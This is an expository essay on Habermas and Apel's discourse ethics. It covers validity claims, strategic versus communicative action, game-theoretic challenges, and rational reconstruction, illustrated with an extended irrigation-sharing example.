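# Communicative rationality and discourse ethics: how Habermas and Apel explain agreement and public justification

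## The problem of justifying norms and where Habermas and Apel began

Discourse ethics is a theory of what justifies moral norms, the rules about what people ought to do. The German philosophers Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) and Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) developed it, mostly from the 1970s on. They held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in an argument where only the quality of the reasons counts. The theory draws on the wider idea of communicative rationality, which is the capacity to coordinate and to settle disputes by giving, testing and accepting reasons. Habermas built a theory of society on that idea, and later a theory of democratic law.

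Suppose twenty farms draw water from one irrigation channel, and in a dry year two of the farmers disagree about how to share it. Anna says each farm should take its turn. Ben, whose land lies near the head of the channel, says each farm may take what it needs as the water passes. Ben can end the quarrel by opening his sluice, since nobody can stop him. Or the farmers can vote, and if eleven of the twenty farms lie upstream, Ben's rule may well win eleven to nine. Or Anna and Ben can agree to split the water between themselves and leave the farms further down dry. After any of these, Anna can still sensibly ask whether the outcome is right, because neither Ben's power to take the water nor a majority vote shows that it is.

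The deal is the hardest of these to dismiss, because it does rest on agreement. Apel discussed such cases in a chapter of *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), edited by Benhabib and Dallmayr. He was arguing against the philosopher Hermann Lübbe, who thought that justifying norms requires only institutional procedures and successful negotiation, as when states settle their whaling quotas. Apel replied that a mafia can negotiate in the same way to protect its drug trade. Someone who signs out of self-interest also privately reserves the option of breaking the deal, so Ben will open the sluice at night if he expects no penalty. Negotiators respond to offers and threats, so they reach a compromise between interests without showing that it is fair to all of them. It can also be good strategy to make a deal at the expense of an absent third party, though ethics forbids it.

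Including all twenty farmers in the bargaining would fix that last fault but not the problem of threats, since Ben's control of the water will get him better terms however many people take part. Apel's argument so far is only negative, so a sceptic can agree that bargaining provides no moral justification and add that nothing else does either.

### Moral scepticism and noncognitivism

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, an excerpt from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, traces modern moral scepticism to a particular picture of truth. Spelled out, the sceptic's argument runs like this:

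1. A sentence can be valid only by being true or false.
2. A sentence is true when it corresponds to a fact.
3. There are no moral facts.
4. So no moral statement is true, and nobody can justify one.

Noncognitivism is the related view that when Anna says that Ben ought to wait his turn, she is expressing disapproval or issuing something like a command, not describing anything. Someone can be a sceptic without being a noncognitivist, or the reverse. A sceptic may think that moral sentences are meant to describe facts but always fail to, and some noncognitivists leave plenty of room for argument, for instance about whether Anna's commands are consistent with one another. But sceptics and noncognitivists both deny that her "ought" reports a moral fact that an observer could find in the world.

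Habermas grants the sceptic that there is no moral order of that kind. But he rejects the opening premise and a view of justification that he thinks accompanies it, on which we justify a sentence by deriving it from basic sentences that are already secure. Habermas thinks there are no such secure sentences, because every justification starts from some background understanding. He proposes instead that to justify a claim is to defend it in public against objections. On this account, truth and moral rightness are two kinds of validity that people establish by the same practice of giving reasons. Rightness is analogous to truth but is not a kind of truth.

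According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he draws the analogy without saying what the analogues are. That seems a little harsh, since the 1998 text does name a common feature, the practice of defending claims with reasons. But this feature shows little, because people also give reasons for their opinions of films, and few conclude that there is a single correct verdict on each film. Habermas also concedes a large difference, which is that agreement reached through argument helps to make a norm valid, whereas it is only a sign that a factual claim is true. He therefore still has to explain how agreement can help to make a norm valid, since Anna and Ben's agreement to dry out their neighbours plainly does not.

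### Reason as the choice of means

Means-ends rationality is the skill of choosing effective means to a given end. If reason were only this, the only test of Ben's rationality would be whether opening the sluice got him his harvest. The sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described the rise of modern economies and bureaucracies as the spread of this kind of rationality, and he doubted that reason could settle conflicts between people's ultimate values.

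In the 1960s Habermas attacked the political form of this outlook, which he called decisionism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, decisionists assume that subjective values clash in a way no argument could resolve even in principle, so leaders must either pick among the values or add them up. The farmers' vote adds them up, but it takes the eleven upstream farmers' wishes as fixed, when an hour with the families at the bottom of the channel might have changed some of them. Habermas also worried about technocracy, in which experts find the best route to "growth" or "stability" and nobody asks which sort of growth people want.

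Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno, who led the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, drew a darker conclusion in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote during the Second World War. They thought that reason, which was supposed to free people, had become an instrument for dominating nature and other people. Habermas, who was Adorno's assistant in the 1950s, shared much of their worry but objected that their conclusion follows only if one mistakes technical control for the whole of reason. He also argued, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that they could not account for the standards by which they condemned modern society. If every use of reason is a form of domination, it is hard to see what a reasoned criticism of domination could appeal to.

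Zurn explains in *Jürgen Habermas* that Habermas regarded science and technology as achievements that people cannot do without while they seek relief from material need. He objected only to treating their kind of reasoning as the sole kind. In a 1968 essay on the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, Habermas separated "labor", which aims at technical control, from "interaction", which aims at mutual understanding under shared norms. This is an early version of the contrast central to his mature theory. He still needed to show that understanding has its own standards, which do not reduce to one person's success in getting what he wants.

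### Kant's test, and why it needs other people

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that reason could judge ends as well as means, and his categorical imperative is the test that Habermas and Apel set out to repair. In its best-known form, it requires each person to act only on a maxim, a personal rule of action, that he could also will as a law for everyone. So Ben asks himself whether he could want every farmer to take the water that passes his sluice. He may well decide that he could, because he prizes independence, would rather have a bad year than answer to a committee, and assumes that the others feel much the same. Anna has no part in this reasoning, because Ben can do it alone. Habermas thinks Kant could overlook this problem because he assumed that people live in fairly similar conditions and can imagine themselves in one another's place. Where outlooks differ, people have to test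 the norm together, each from his own point of view. Thomas McCarthy, introducing Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), therefore insists that arguments a theorist plays out in his own mind are no substitute for real ones. A Kantian will answer that the test concerns what any rational agent could will, so Ben's tastes are irrelevant. Perhaps so, but somebody then has to say which of Ben's concerns are mere tastes, and Anna and Ben may disagree about that too. Apel also wanted a proof of the moral law, which Kant had given up trying to prove and called a "fact of pure reason".

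### What a speaker does with a sentence

Apel and Habermas looked for the missing standard in everyday conversation. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin and the American philosopher John Searle had already treated speech as a kind of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their approach with the sentence "the ice is thin". Someone who calls this out to a skater states a proposition about the ice, which is true or false. In saying it, the speaker also warns the skater, and Austin called this the illocutionary act. If the skater turns back or takes fright as a result, that is the perlocutionary effect. If the skater understands the warning but laughs and skates on, the speaker has still warned him.

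Now suppose the ice is a foot thick and the speaker wants the pond to himself. His trick works only if the skater thinks the warning is honest. He can openly say "I warn you", but he cannot announce that he is lying to get rid of the skater and still expect the lie to work. Habermas concluded from such cases that using language to manipulate people is parasitic on using it to reach understanding with them. According to the encyclopedia, most commentators think his argument fails to establish this. The example also gives some reason for caution, because a speaker can seek an effect on the hearer without hiding it. A friend who shouts the same warning also wants the skater to turn back, and would happily say so.

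A speaker who warns someone implicitly vouches for what he says and could give reasons for it if challenged. Habermas calls this implied guarantee a validity claim, and his theory starts from it.

### Two philosophers and fifty years of work

Habermas was born in Düsseldorf on 18 June 1929 and grew up in Gummersbach. He had a cleft palate, which required operations in childhood and affected his speech all his life, and he thought this might partly explain his interest in communication. At fifteen, with the war nearly lost, he was called up to the western front. Soon afterwards he learned of the Nazi crimes from broadcasts of the Nuremberg trials and from films of the camps. The silence that followed angered him as a student. In 1953 he publicly attacked the philosopher Martin Heidegger for reissuing, without explanation, lectures from 1935 that praised the "inner truth and greatness" of the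 Nazi movement. Nicholls, in *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)*, argues that this background matters to all of Habermas's work, and that his major books are tied to the political problems of the later twentieth century. That may be right as history, but it does not settle whether a claim about what all arguers presuppose is true, since a claim can have a local origin and still hold generally.

Apel was Habermas's friend and frequent collaborator. According to Zurn, Apel introduced him to the American pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce, John Dewey and George Herbert Mead. Peirce had linked truth to what a community of inquirers would agree on, and Apel made that community the ideal partner in every serious argument, including arguments about ethics. From 1971 to 1981 Habermas was a director of a Max Planck institute in Starnberg, near Munich, where he prepared his main work.

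| Year | Work | What the author set out to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Apel's essay on the communication community, in *Transformation der Philosophie* | Prove the norms of a minimal ethics from what communication presupposes |
| 1976 | Habermas, "What Is Universal Pragmatics?" | Describe the conditions any speaker must meet to reach understanding with a hearer |
| 1981 | Habermas, *The Theory of Communicative Action* | Build a theory of society on those conditions |
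| 1983 | Habermas, "Discourse Ethics" | Derive a moral principle from the rules of argument |
| 1992 | Habermas, *Between Facts and Norms* | Explain what makes law and democratic government legitimate |
| 1996–1999 | Habermas's later essays on morality and truth | Restate the moral principle and compare rightness with truth |

Apel and Habermas disagreed about how much a philosopher can prove. Apel claimed that the basic norm of argument has an ultimate justification, because nobody can dispute it without relying on it. Habermas thought this claim was too strong. He continued revising and publishing into his nineties, and died in Starnberg on 14 March 2026, aged 96 (Dege and Braun, 2026, *Celebrated philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies aged 96*). In *Jürgen Habermas*, an obituary for the Max Planck Society, Renn (2026) reports that Habermas objected, in one of his last public statements, to naming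 an AI system for conflict resolution after him. Habermas held that people cannot delegate human understanding to a machine.

### The chain of claims

The theory that came out of this work rests on four claims, each of which takes the previous one further.

1. Speech commits us to reasons. When Ben tells Anna that his rule is fair, he implies that he could defend it.
2. Argument has rules. If Ben does defend it, he has to let her question him, and he may not win by threatening to close the channel.
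3. The rules support a moral principle. Because of what Anna and Ben accept by arguing at all, a norm about the water is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept it.
4. The principle guides public justification. Citizens and lawmakers can use the same standard, suitably adapted, to tell a legitimate law from one that merely has force behind it.

Someone can accept the early claims without accepting the step from rules of argument to a moral principle. That step has drawn the most criticism because it is supposed to derive morality from premises that are not yet moral. According to the abstract of *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics*, the principle was meant to follow from a theory of meaning, but neither Habermas nor his followers have managed to derive it formally. Habermas later said he had reached the principle by "abduction", which means proposing a hypothesis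 that would make sense of the matter and is much weaker than proof.

The political claim does not depend entirely on this step. By 1992 Habermas had formulated his general principle of agreement to cover all norms, including legal ones, so a law's legitimacy no longer had to be derived from morality. Losing the moral principle would affect the two farmers' dispute more directly. Anna could then show at most that Ben has to hear her out for as long as he chooses to argue with her, and whether he has to share the water would remain an open question.

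## What speakers commit themselves to when they try to reach understanding

Ben is committed to defending his rule, and Habermas thinks that people take on similar commitments in almost everything they say to one another in earnest, including remarks about the weather. He tried to show this with a theory of how language works. He first called it "universal pragmatics", because it is meant to cover speakers of any language, but by 1979 he preferred "formal pragmatics". Linguists who study language in use often look at particular settings, such as how doctors talk to patients, whereas Habermas looked for rules that competent speakers follow in every setting. He studies utterances, which are sentences that someone addresses to someone else on a particular occasion, because the same sentence can serve as a warning to one person and an excuse to another.

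### Three functions of language and three validity claims

In *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas (1998) builds on the psychologist Karl Bühler's model, in which language serves three functions at once. If Ben shouts "the sluice is stuck", he represents a state of the channel, expresses a belief and perhaps some annoyance, and appeals to Anna to come and help. Habermas makes the speaker answerable for all three, which considerably changes the appeal to the hearer. A shepherd's whistle appeals to the dog and either works or doesn't. In Habermas's account, the speaker sets up a relationship with the hearer, who can ask whether the speaker had any right to do so.

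A speaker who wants to reach understanding makes three validity claims with each utterance. He claims that what he states or takes for granted is true, that he is acting rightly towards the hearer in speaking as he does, and that he is sincere. Usually he emphasizes one claim and leaves the others in the background. The hearer can accept or reject any of them. Habermas gives the example of a professor who asks a student to bring her a glass of water during a seminar. If the student hears this as a request and not as a mere show of power, he can refuse in three ways, one for each claim.

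| Validity claim | What the professor vouches for | How the student contests it | Speech acts that put this claim first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The facts she takes for granted are as she supposes | The nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the seminar ends | Statements, predictions, explanations |
| Rightness | She may properly ask this of him | She can't treat him like one of her employees | Orders, promises, appointments |
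| Sincerity | She means what she says | She only wants to make him look bad in front of the others | Confessions, disclosures of feeling |

Habermas argues that although a request is neither true nor false, nobody can make one without assuming some facts. The professor assumes that there is water within reach, and the student disputes this by bringing up the tap. Habermas also finds a claim to rightness in plain statements, because telling people a fact is a way of acting toward them. A report can therefore be out of place, or a disclosure hurtful, even when every word is true.

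Truth and sincerity are easy to confuse, since anyone who sincerely asserts something believes it is true. Habermas distinguishes them using the example of a murderer's confession. The murderer may mean what he says but be wrong about what happened, and a judge with enough evidence would then criticize the confession as untrue. He may also try to lie but accidentally tell the truth, in which case the judge would criticize the confession as insincere.

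The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat thought that one claim was enough. "I am in pain", said by Ben, is true exactly when "Ben is in pain" is true, so he saw no need for a separate claim to sincerity. Habermas answers that people who say they are in pain are mainly expressing the pain, not reporting something they have found out. This seems right about pain, but if a validity claim is one that the speaker could back with reasons, sincerity fits the definition poorly. Ben can show Anna evidence that the sluice is stuck and give her arguments that his rule is fair, but he can't argue her into believing that he means what he says. Habermas concedes that only Ben's later conduct can make that credible.

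### Other grounds for refusal

Habermas holds that there are exactly three validity claims, and that a hearer who rejects an intelligible utterance contests at least one of them. He admits that only a worked-out theory of speech acts could establish this number, and he relies on examples instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Dorschel objected that people also reject utterances because of their volume or style. A student might refuse a request, for example, because the speaker is shouting.

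Habermas can easily answer that shouting at students breaks a norm, so the student is contesting rightness after all. But rightness then covers bad manners and clumsy phrasing as well as injustice, and the more it covers, the less interesting it is that every speaker claims it. Habermas later needs a kind of rightness that moral norms can have, and a rule against professors shouting does little to establish it. He deals differently with relevance, one of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Habermas says that hearers judge relevance against a whole conversation, so they can't test it by saying yes or no to a single utterance. He adds that some social gatherings almost require a certain amount of redundant talk.

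The student might also just say, "I'd rather not," without thinking that the professor was wrong to ask, insincere, or mistaken about the tap. This problem hardly arises with orders, because someone who accepts an order as legitimate has accepted that he should obey it. A request for a favour leaves the hearer free to refuse, which is part of what makes it a favour. Habermas could say that the student is denying that the professor has any claim on his help, but she may never have thought she had one.

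The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument for exactly three kinds of claim begs the question, and that the scheme is best treated as an assumption on which other parts of the theory depend. Finding a fourth kind would not undermine the later argument about morality, which requires that speakers make claims to rightness and owe reasons for them.

### Understanding and acceptability

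Habermas also wanted to show that the commitment to give reasons is part of the meaning of what people say. He drew on the British philosopher Michael Dummett (1925–2011), who proposed that we understand a sentence when we know what would justify someone in asserting it. Dummett was objecting to a common view in the philosophy of language, that we understand a sentence when we know what would make it true. He pointed out that for many sentences nobody could ever find out whether they are true. For instance, we understand the claim that a man who never faced danger was brave, though nothing he did can settle whether it is true. Habermas extended Dummett's proposal from assertions to speech acts of every kind: "We understand a speech act when we know what makes it acceptable."

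When a flight attendant tells a passenger to stop smoking shortly before landing, he has to know what would count as complying, which is putting out his cigarette, to understand her. He also has to know what could entitle her to give the instruction, in this case the safety regulations. Someone who hears a forecast of rain likewise has to know what would make it true and what grounds the forecaster could have for believing it. Hearers seldom ask for these grounds. According to Habermas, the passenger complies because the attendant implicitly guarantees that she could supply them. This guarantee, which he calls a warranty, can move the passenger to comply even if the regulations turn out to be silly. Habermas uses this idea to explain how people can coordinate their actions by talking, without threats.

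The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath objects that Dummett's proposal can't be extended this far. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Dummett tied meaning to justification because he wanted to explain how people with a limited stock of words and rules can understand sentences they have never met before. If I know when I may assert "the sluice is stuck" and when I may assert "the field is dry", I can work out when I may assert both together. Illocutionary force, which makes an utterance a warning, a request or a promise, isn't built up from parts in this way, so Dummett's reason for bringing justification into meaning doesn't apply to requests and promises. Heath infers that truth may be the only validity claim that helps determine what utterances mean.

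Cases that favour Heath are easy to find. The book of Deuteronomy forbids people to wear cloth woven from wool and linen together. Readers understand the ban, though scholars still disagree about its purpose. Habermas later required only that the hearer know the kinds of reasons a speaker could offer. Readers of Deuteronomy presumably know this, since the text presents the ban as a divine command. But someone can know what kind of reason would count without accepting any reason of that kind. Habermas needs the acceptance too, because he wants the commitments people make in speech to carry over into what they do next.

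One could reject Habermas's theory of meaning and still accept that speakers owe reasons for their claims. If Ben tells Anna "my rule is fair," she may understand him without knowing a single argument for the rule, and he may still owe her one. His obligation would then come from how people make claims to one another and would have little to do with the meaning of his words. This is less than Habermas wanted, but it keeps the link between making a claim and owing a reason, which he later uses in his ethics.

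### Communicative and strategic action

Max Weber classified actions by how much the agent takes into account, from habit up to a full weighing of means, ends, values and consequences. Habermas thought that this scheme, which starts from one person with a goal, leaves out how people coordinate their plans. He thought it better to start from a distinction that Weber drew but did not develop, between an economic order, which can be stable because people's interests happen to fit together, and a legal order, which is stable because people recognize its norms.

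Habermas calls an action instrumental when the agent follows technical rules to bring about some state of affairs, as when Ben repairs his pump. In strategic action, the agent pursues his own ends by trying to influence other people's decisions. In communicative action, people coordinate their plans by reaching agreement on validity claims. They still have their own goals, but they pursue them only if they can reconcile their plans on the basis of a shared view of the situation. Habermas treats strategic and communicative action as different types of action, rather than two descriptions that fit any action equally well. He also thinks that participants can generally tell from their own perspective whether they are trying to influence someone or to come to an understanding, though lies, threats and bargains are difficult cases for this view.

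Suppose Ben tells Anna that the channel will be closed tonight so that she will stay at home while he takes the water. This is concealed strategic action, like the false warning to the skater, but concealment doesn't require a false statement. In one of Habermas's examples, a host tells a story late in the evening to delay a guest's departure. The story may be true, but Habermas classifies the action as strategic because the host keeps his purpose to himself. That seems too strict for a host who would cheerfully admit that he wants company. The earlier example of the friend who shouts a warning about thin ice raised the same doubt. If the skater turns back because he accepts the friend's warning, Habermas counts this as a result of their agreement, not as an effect the friend produced in him. This reply doesn't cover the host, because the guest who stays for another story hasn't agreed to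 anything.

A speaker who makes a threat doesn't need to hide his aim. If Ben says "stay away from the sluice" with a large dog at his side, Anna knows both what he means and what he wants. Habermas had first distinguished strategic speech by its undeclared aims, so he had to add an openly strategic kind. He says that a bare demand like Ben's carries a power claim. Anna understands it when she knows what she is supposed to do and why Ben expects her to obey, which in this case is the dog. A flight attendant who tells a passenger to stop smoking might be just as blunt. If the passenger resists, though, she will refer him to the regulations, and if he disputes those, he can demand a justification. But airlines also fine people who smoke, and a passenger who obeys only because of the fine is treating a legitimate instruction as a threat, so the attendant does not entirely determine which type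 of action takes place.

Bargains are the most mixed case because they combine inducements with validity claims. Habermas groups rewards with threats because both influence the hearer's motives without giving him a reason to think the demand is justified. If Anna offers Ben two hundred euros for two nights of water, the money may persuade him, but it has no bearing on whether twenty farms are sharing the channel fairly. Yet Anna and Ben also make and accept validity claims. Ben believes her when she says she has the money, they agree on how much water the channel carries, and when he says "done" he makes a promise that she can hold him to.

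Habermas later distinguished weak from strong communicative action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as his response to the worry that he confuses understanding an utterance with agreeing on a norm. In weak communicative action, speakers make claims to truth, and hearers use what they learn about the world to decide what to do. In strong communicative action, speakers also make claims to rightness and give one another reasons that rest on shared norms and bind their wills. When Anna and Ben compare their measurements of the channel, they act communicatively in the weak sense, even though the price will depend on what each can offer or withhold. If Ben later asks why he should keep a bargain that he could safely break, Anna can engage in strong communicative action by appealing to a norm about promises, or she can warn him about what will happen to his pump, which gives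 him a reason that doesn't rest on a shared norm.

### The argument that strategic speech is parasitic

Habermas calls the use of language to reach understanding the "original mode". His argument that strategic uses are parasitic on it has roughly these steps:

1. Every speech act has an illocutionary aim that the hearer can gather from the words themselves. A speaker who warns someone wants her to take his words as a warning and to accept it.
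2. A speaker who wants some further, undeclared result can get it by means of the speech act only if he first achieves the illocutionary aim.
3. He achieves the illocutionary aim because the hearer assumes that he is trying to reach understanding and vouches for his validity claims.
4. Speakers can reach understanding without pursuing any undeclared result.
5. So the strategic use of language depends on the communicative use, and the communicative use does not depend on the strategic one.

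From this Habermas concludes that communicative rationality is not just a special case of choosing effective means.

Lies fit the argument well, since Ben's lie about the channel works only if Anna understands it, believes it, and takes him to be honest. But threats don't fit step 3, because Anna only has to understand Ben's threat and believe that he would carry it out. She need not suppose that he is trying to agree with her about anything or that he could justify himself. The argument therefore shows at most that all strategic speech depends on hearers understanding what speakers mean. Only some of it depends on hearers accepting validity claims, and it is hard to see why any of it should depend on the strong agreement about norms that matters for ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Habermas leaves it unclear whether the "original mode" includes such agreement. It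 also points out that he had redefined Austin's terms so that illocutionary aims belong to communicative action from the start, so he assumes much of what he sets out to prove.

Even if the argument were sound up to step 5, the conclusion about rationality would not follow. Forged banknotes work only because people accept genuine ones, but people accept genuine ones out of self-interest, because they expect others to accept them too. Similarly, liars may depend on honest speakers who are themselves honest out of self-interest. To rule this out, Habermas would have to show that pursuing one's own ends can't explain honest speech either.

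### Whether self-interest can explain language

The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff rejects all of Habermas's arguments for a separate communicative rationality and defends the traditional view that all rationality is means-ends rationality. On this view, Anna gives Ben reasons because people who are convinced make more reliable neighbours, and she listens to his reasons because she would rather not be wrong about the channel. Steinhoff also attacked Habermas's 1981 definition, which says that participants in communicative action pursue only illocutionary aims. Hardly anyone talks merely to be understood and believed. Habermas later allowed participants to have further aims, provided that they pursue their illocutionary aims without reservation and achieve the further ones through them. The amended definition is more realistic, but it gives Steinhoff's view some support, because it makes reaching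 understanding look a good deal like a means.

The political scientist James Johnson was among the critics who objected to Habermas's tendency to describe strategic agents as people who calculate only their own advantage and cooperate only as long as it pays. A fundraiser who flatters a rich donor to help a children's hospital is acting strategically without being selfish. Strategic agents can also cooperate for a long time. Suppose the twenty farmers take the water in turn, and each knows that if he cheats, the others will cut him off for the rest of the season. If they all expect to farm there for decades, each may well do better by keeping to the rota, even if nobody believes it is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards selfishness and isolation as incidental to the distinction Habermas wants to draw, so he could drop them without losing it. Still, the farmers' rota is the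 kind of stable arrangement that he wanted communicative action to explain, and self-interest seems to explain it, though it doesn't yet explain how the farmers managed to tell one another what the rota was.

Heath's article *Is Language a Game?* (1996) concerns game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Game theorists had shown that the models of action used in economics are special cases of a more general framework, and Heath thinks this revived the temptation to apply such models to all of social life. In his book *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* (2001), he argues that purely strategic reasoning can't explain how people use language. He relies on results from game theory, so he doesn't need Habermas's disputed reading of Austin.

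Two people can be rational, and know this about each other, and still fail to communicate, as a simple signalling game shows. Ben can see whether water is coming down the channel, which happens half the time, and Anna can't. He calls "yes" or "no", and she then opens her gate or leaves it shut. Each gains one unit if the gate is open when water comes or shut when it doesn't, and nothing otherwise. If Ben calls "yes" exactly when water is coming, and Anna opens the gate exactly when she hears "yes", neither can gain by doing something else. The opposite code, in which "yes" means that no water is coming, is just as stable. But Ben might also call "yes" every time while Anna ignores him. His call then has no effect on what she does, and she would learn nothing by listening, so neither can do better by changing alone. They average half a unit each, although either code would give them a full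 unit. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

If their interests conflict, so that Ben gains whenever Anna's gate is shut, he will call out whichever word makes her shut it, whether or not water is coming. Anna therefore can't learn anything from either word.

A defender of the instrumental view will say that precedent picks out one code from many possible ones, and that once people use it, each has a reason to go along. This is a good reply when people's interests coincide. When they conflict, the defender can appeal to reputation, because Ben will want Anna to believe him next year as well. How much reputation can explain is partly an empirical question, and people quite often believe strangers they will never meet again. A review of Heath's book in *Philosophy & Social Criticism* concludes that his analysis confirms Habermas's claim that communicative rationality is irreducible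 to instrumental rationality. According to *Can Strategic Reasoning Alone Account for the Formation of Social Norms?* (2010), Heath even thinks that Habermas's critique of instrumental reason was not critical enough.

Heath's support is limited, however, because he replaces Habermas's concept of communicative action with a theory in which people act both on their interests and on social norms that they have learned to respect. If he is right, calculation alone doesn't explain why words have stable meanings or why people trust them. But a trained readiness to follow the local rules of speech might be enough to explain both, without an orientation towards agreement and its three validity claims.

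### Whether a society could do without communicative action

An individual can opt out of communicative action on a given occasion. Maeve Cooke, introducing Habermas's essays, writes that when people's background agreement breaks down, they can start acting strategically, stop talking, or move to discourse and examine the disputed claim by argument. Habermas's unavoidability thesis concerns whole societies, which he thinks cannot, in general, take the first two options. He wanted this result because he needed a standard for criticizing societies. In *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, a review of Heath's book, Wright describes Habermas as defending the possibility of such criticism against both postmodern relativists and empirical social theorists. If everyone has to rely on giving reasons, a critic who appeals to that practice isn't merely imposing his own taste.

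Habermas (1984), in *The Theory of Communicative Action*, argues as follows:

1. The human species maintains itself through activities that its members coordinate with one another.
2. They coordinate these activities by communicating, and in some areas of life by communicating with the aim of reaching agreement.
3. So the species can't reproduce itself unless people satisfy the conditions of the rationality that belongs to communicative action.

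The second premise is limited to some areas of life because Habermas does not think that people coordinate everything by agreement. In markets and bureaucracies, people coordinate largely through money and power, without having to convince one another first. He regards this as a relief, since reaching an understanding about every purchase would be exhausting. The areas the premise covers belong to what he calls the lifeworld, the stock of shared background knowledge that people draw on in families, everyday life and civil society. Parents, for example, can hardly teach a child to speak, or to tell right from wrong, by strategic manipulation alone. Habermas adds that markets and bureaucracies themselves need an anchor in the lifeworld. Buyers and sellers, for instance, have to share some idea of who owns what.

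This argument is plausible, but it does not establish how much communicative action a society needs. It does not rule out a country lasting for centuries while its people settle all public business through prices and orders and reason with one another only at home.

The necessity is also weak in other respects. Habermas offers a kind of transcendental argument, which starts from something people undeniably do and works back to what makes it possible. Kant expected such arguments to yield certainty. Habermas's version can't, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because human beings live by language only as a contingent fact. No law of logic or physics forbids creatures who coordinate in some other way, as ants do with chemical trails. Habermas's account of what speakers presuppose may also be wrong, and Dorschel and Heath both give reasons to think parts of it are. Habermas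 claims only that people like us, in modern societies, have no workable substitute for language as a way of coordinating and holding together.

Habermas also does not mean that speakers have a duty. One commentator summarized his thesis as saying that speakers are "required" to be truthful and to regard their acts as right. Habermas objected that he did not intend the word's normative sense, and he preferred to speak of general conditions that people have to satisfy to reach agreement. When Ben lies to Anna about the channel, he exploits a practice that he and everyone else depend on, but the theory of language does not by itself show that he ought not to lie.

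## Rational reconstruction as a method

Habermas says that speakers have to presuppose certain things, yet hardly any speaker could list them. Ben would probably be surprised to hear that he makes three validity claims whenever he shouts about the sluice. Habermas thinks Ben knows the rules of speech much as a cyclist knows how to balance, without being able to say how. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle called this "know-how", as opposed to "know-that", the kind of knowledge one can state. Habermas sets out to turn the know-how of competent participants into explicit rules, a method he calls rational reconstruction and took mainly from linguistics.

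### A grammatical intuition

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky tried to state the rules that allow speakers to form and recognize sentences they have never met. English speakers accept "Anna blames herself" and reject "Anna thinks that Ben blames herself", although they can guess what the second sentence means. Suppose a linguist first proposes that "herself" needs a woman mentioned earlier in the sentence. That can't be the whole rule, because the rejected sentence mentions Anna. So she adds that the woman has to appear in the same clause as "herself". But speakers also reject "Anna's brother blames herself", where Anna is in the same clause. The linguist then has to say that "herself" refers back to a whole phrase, such as the subject, and not to a name inside it. Few speakers could have told her this rule, though they hear at once that the sentence is wrong.

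The linguist has picked a competence that people share, asked for their judgements on examples and counterexamples, and stated a rule that would explain those judgements. She can then check how well the rule fits what others have found about different languages or how children learn to talk. Habermas recommends starting with cases on which speakers agree, then using the rule to decide the doubtful ones. He admits that this is circular, because the theory affects how the linguist treats the data that are supposed to test it, but he thinks all research is circular in this way.

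The psycholinguist Willem Levelt objected that judging sentences is a different skill from speaking, which children acquire late, so a theory built on judgements might describe only the skill of judging. Habermas replied that the judgements are merely evidence about the skill that produces sentences. Psychologists had also found such judgements unreliable. Habermas answered that the linguist has to draw out a speaker's intuitions with well-chosen comparisons, rather than record them as fixed readings. That is sensible, but the choice of comparisons can also lead speakers towards the answer the linguist wants.

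### The practice of asserting

The same procedure works on assertions. If Ben says, "The sluice is stuck, but I don't believe it," Anna will be baffled. Yet both halves could be true together, and Anna could say "The sluice is stuck, but Ben doesn't believe it" without sounding odd, so the oddity must come from Ben's asserting it himself. "The sluice is stuck, but I have no reason at all to think so" is odd in a similar way, whereas "I'd guess the sluice is stuck, but I've no idea really" is fine. These judgements suggest a rule that anyone who asserts something vouches that they believe it and have some reason to.

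If Anna asks Ben how he knows, and he answers "I'm just saying", he has more or less taken the assertion back. But if he answers "I can't tell you who told me", the assertion stands, and Anna may well accept it. So the rule can't require a speaker to give his reasons whenever anyone asks. It requires at most that he has reasons or can rely on someone who does. The rule also has to exclude an actor who says the words on stage, because he doesn't vouch for anything.

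Habermas extends this commitment to all speech acts. In the introduction to Habermas (2001), which contains his 1971 Princeton lectures, the translator infers that the possibility of criticism is part of the structure of language. The sluice examples support the commitment for assertions, but they are less decisive than the "herself" examples. Philosophers of language still dispute whether someone who asserts something must know it or need only believe it on good grounds. Judgements about requests and promises are even less uniform, as the example of the student who would simply rather not fetch the water suggests.

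### How reconstruction differs from its neighbours

If a sociologist recorded a thousand conversations and found that people seldom back up what they say, this would be an empirical generalization about behaviour. It would no more refute the rule about assertion than slips of the tongue refute a grammar. It would count against the rule if competent speakers saw nothing wrong with asserting things for no reason. Habermas also contrasts reconstruction with natural science. Physicists can show that people are mistaken in thinking that heavier stones fall faster, but a linguist can't show English speakers that "Anna blames herself" is bad English. She can only discover that she has described their intuitions wrongly or collected them badly.

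Interpretation has a different aim from rational reconstruction. If Anna says "it's stuck again" and Ben asks what she means, he wants to know which thing is stuck. A translator wants the same sort of answer. Someone who reconstructs the practice of reporting looks for the rules that allowed Anna to make a report, which would be the same whatever was stuck.

Kant's transcendental arguments are closer to what Habermas is doing, but Kant thought he could establish the conditions of experience a priori, that is, without relying on observation. A linguist can't establish the rules of a language this way by thinking about her own speech. The rules may be a priori for the speaker, who uses them without checking, but the linguist has to ask other speakers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seyla Benhabib distinguishes strong transcendental arguments, which try to prove that our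 world or our consciousness could not exist without certain conditions, from weak ones, which show only that a practice must meet certain conditions to count as a practice of that kind. For example, people who shout slogans at each other and ignore all replies aren't having an argument.

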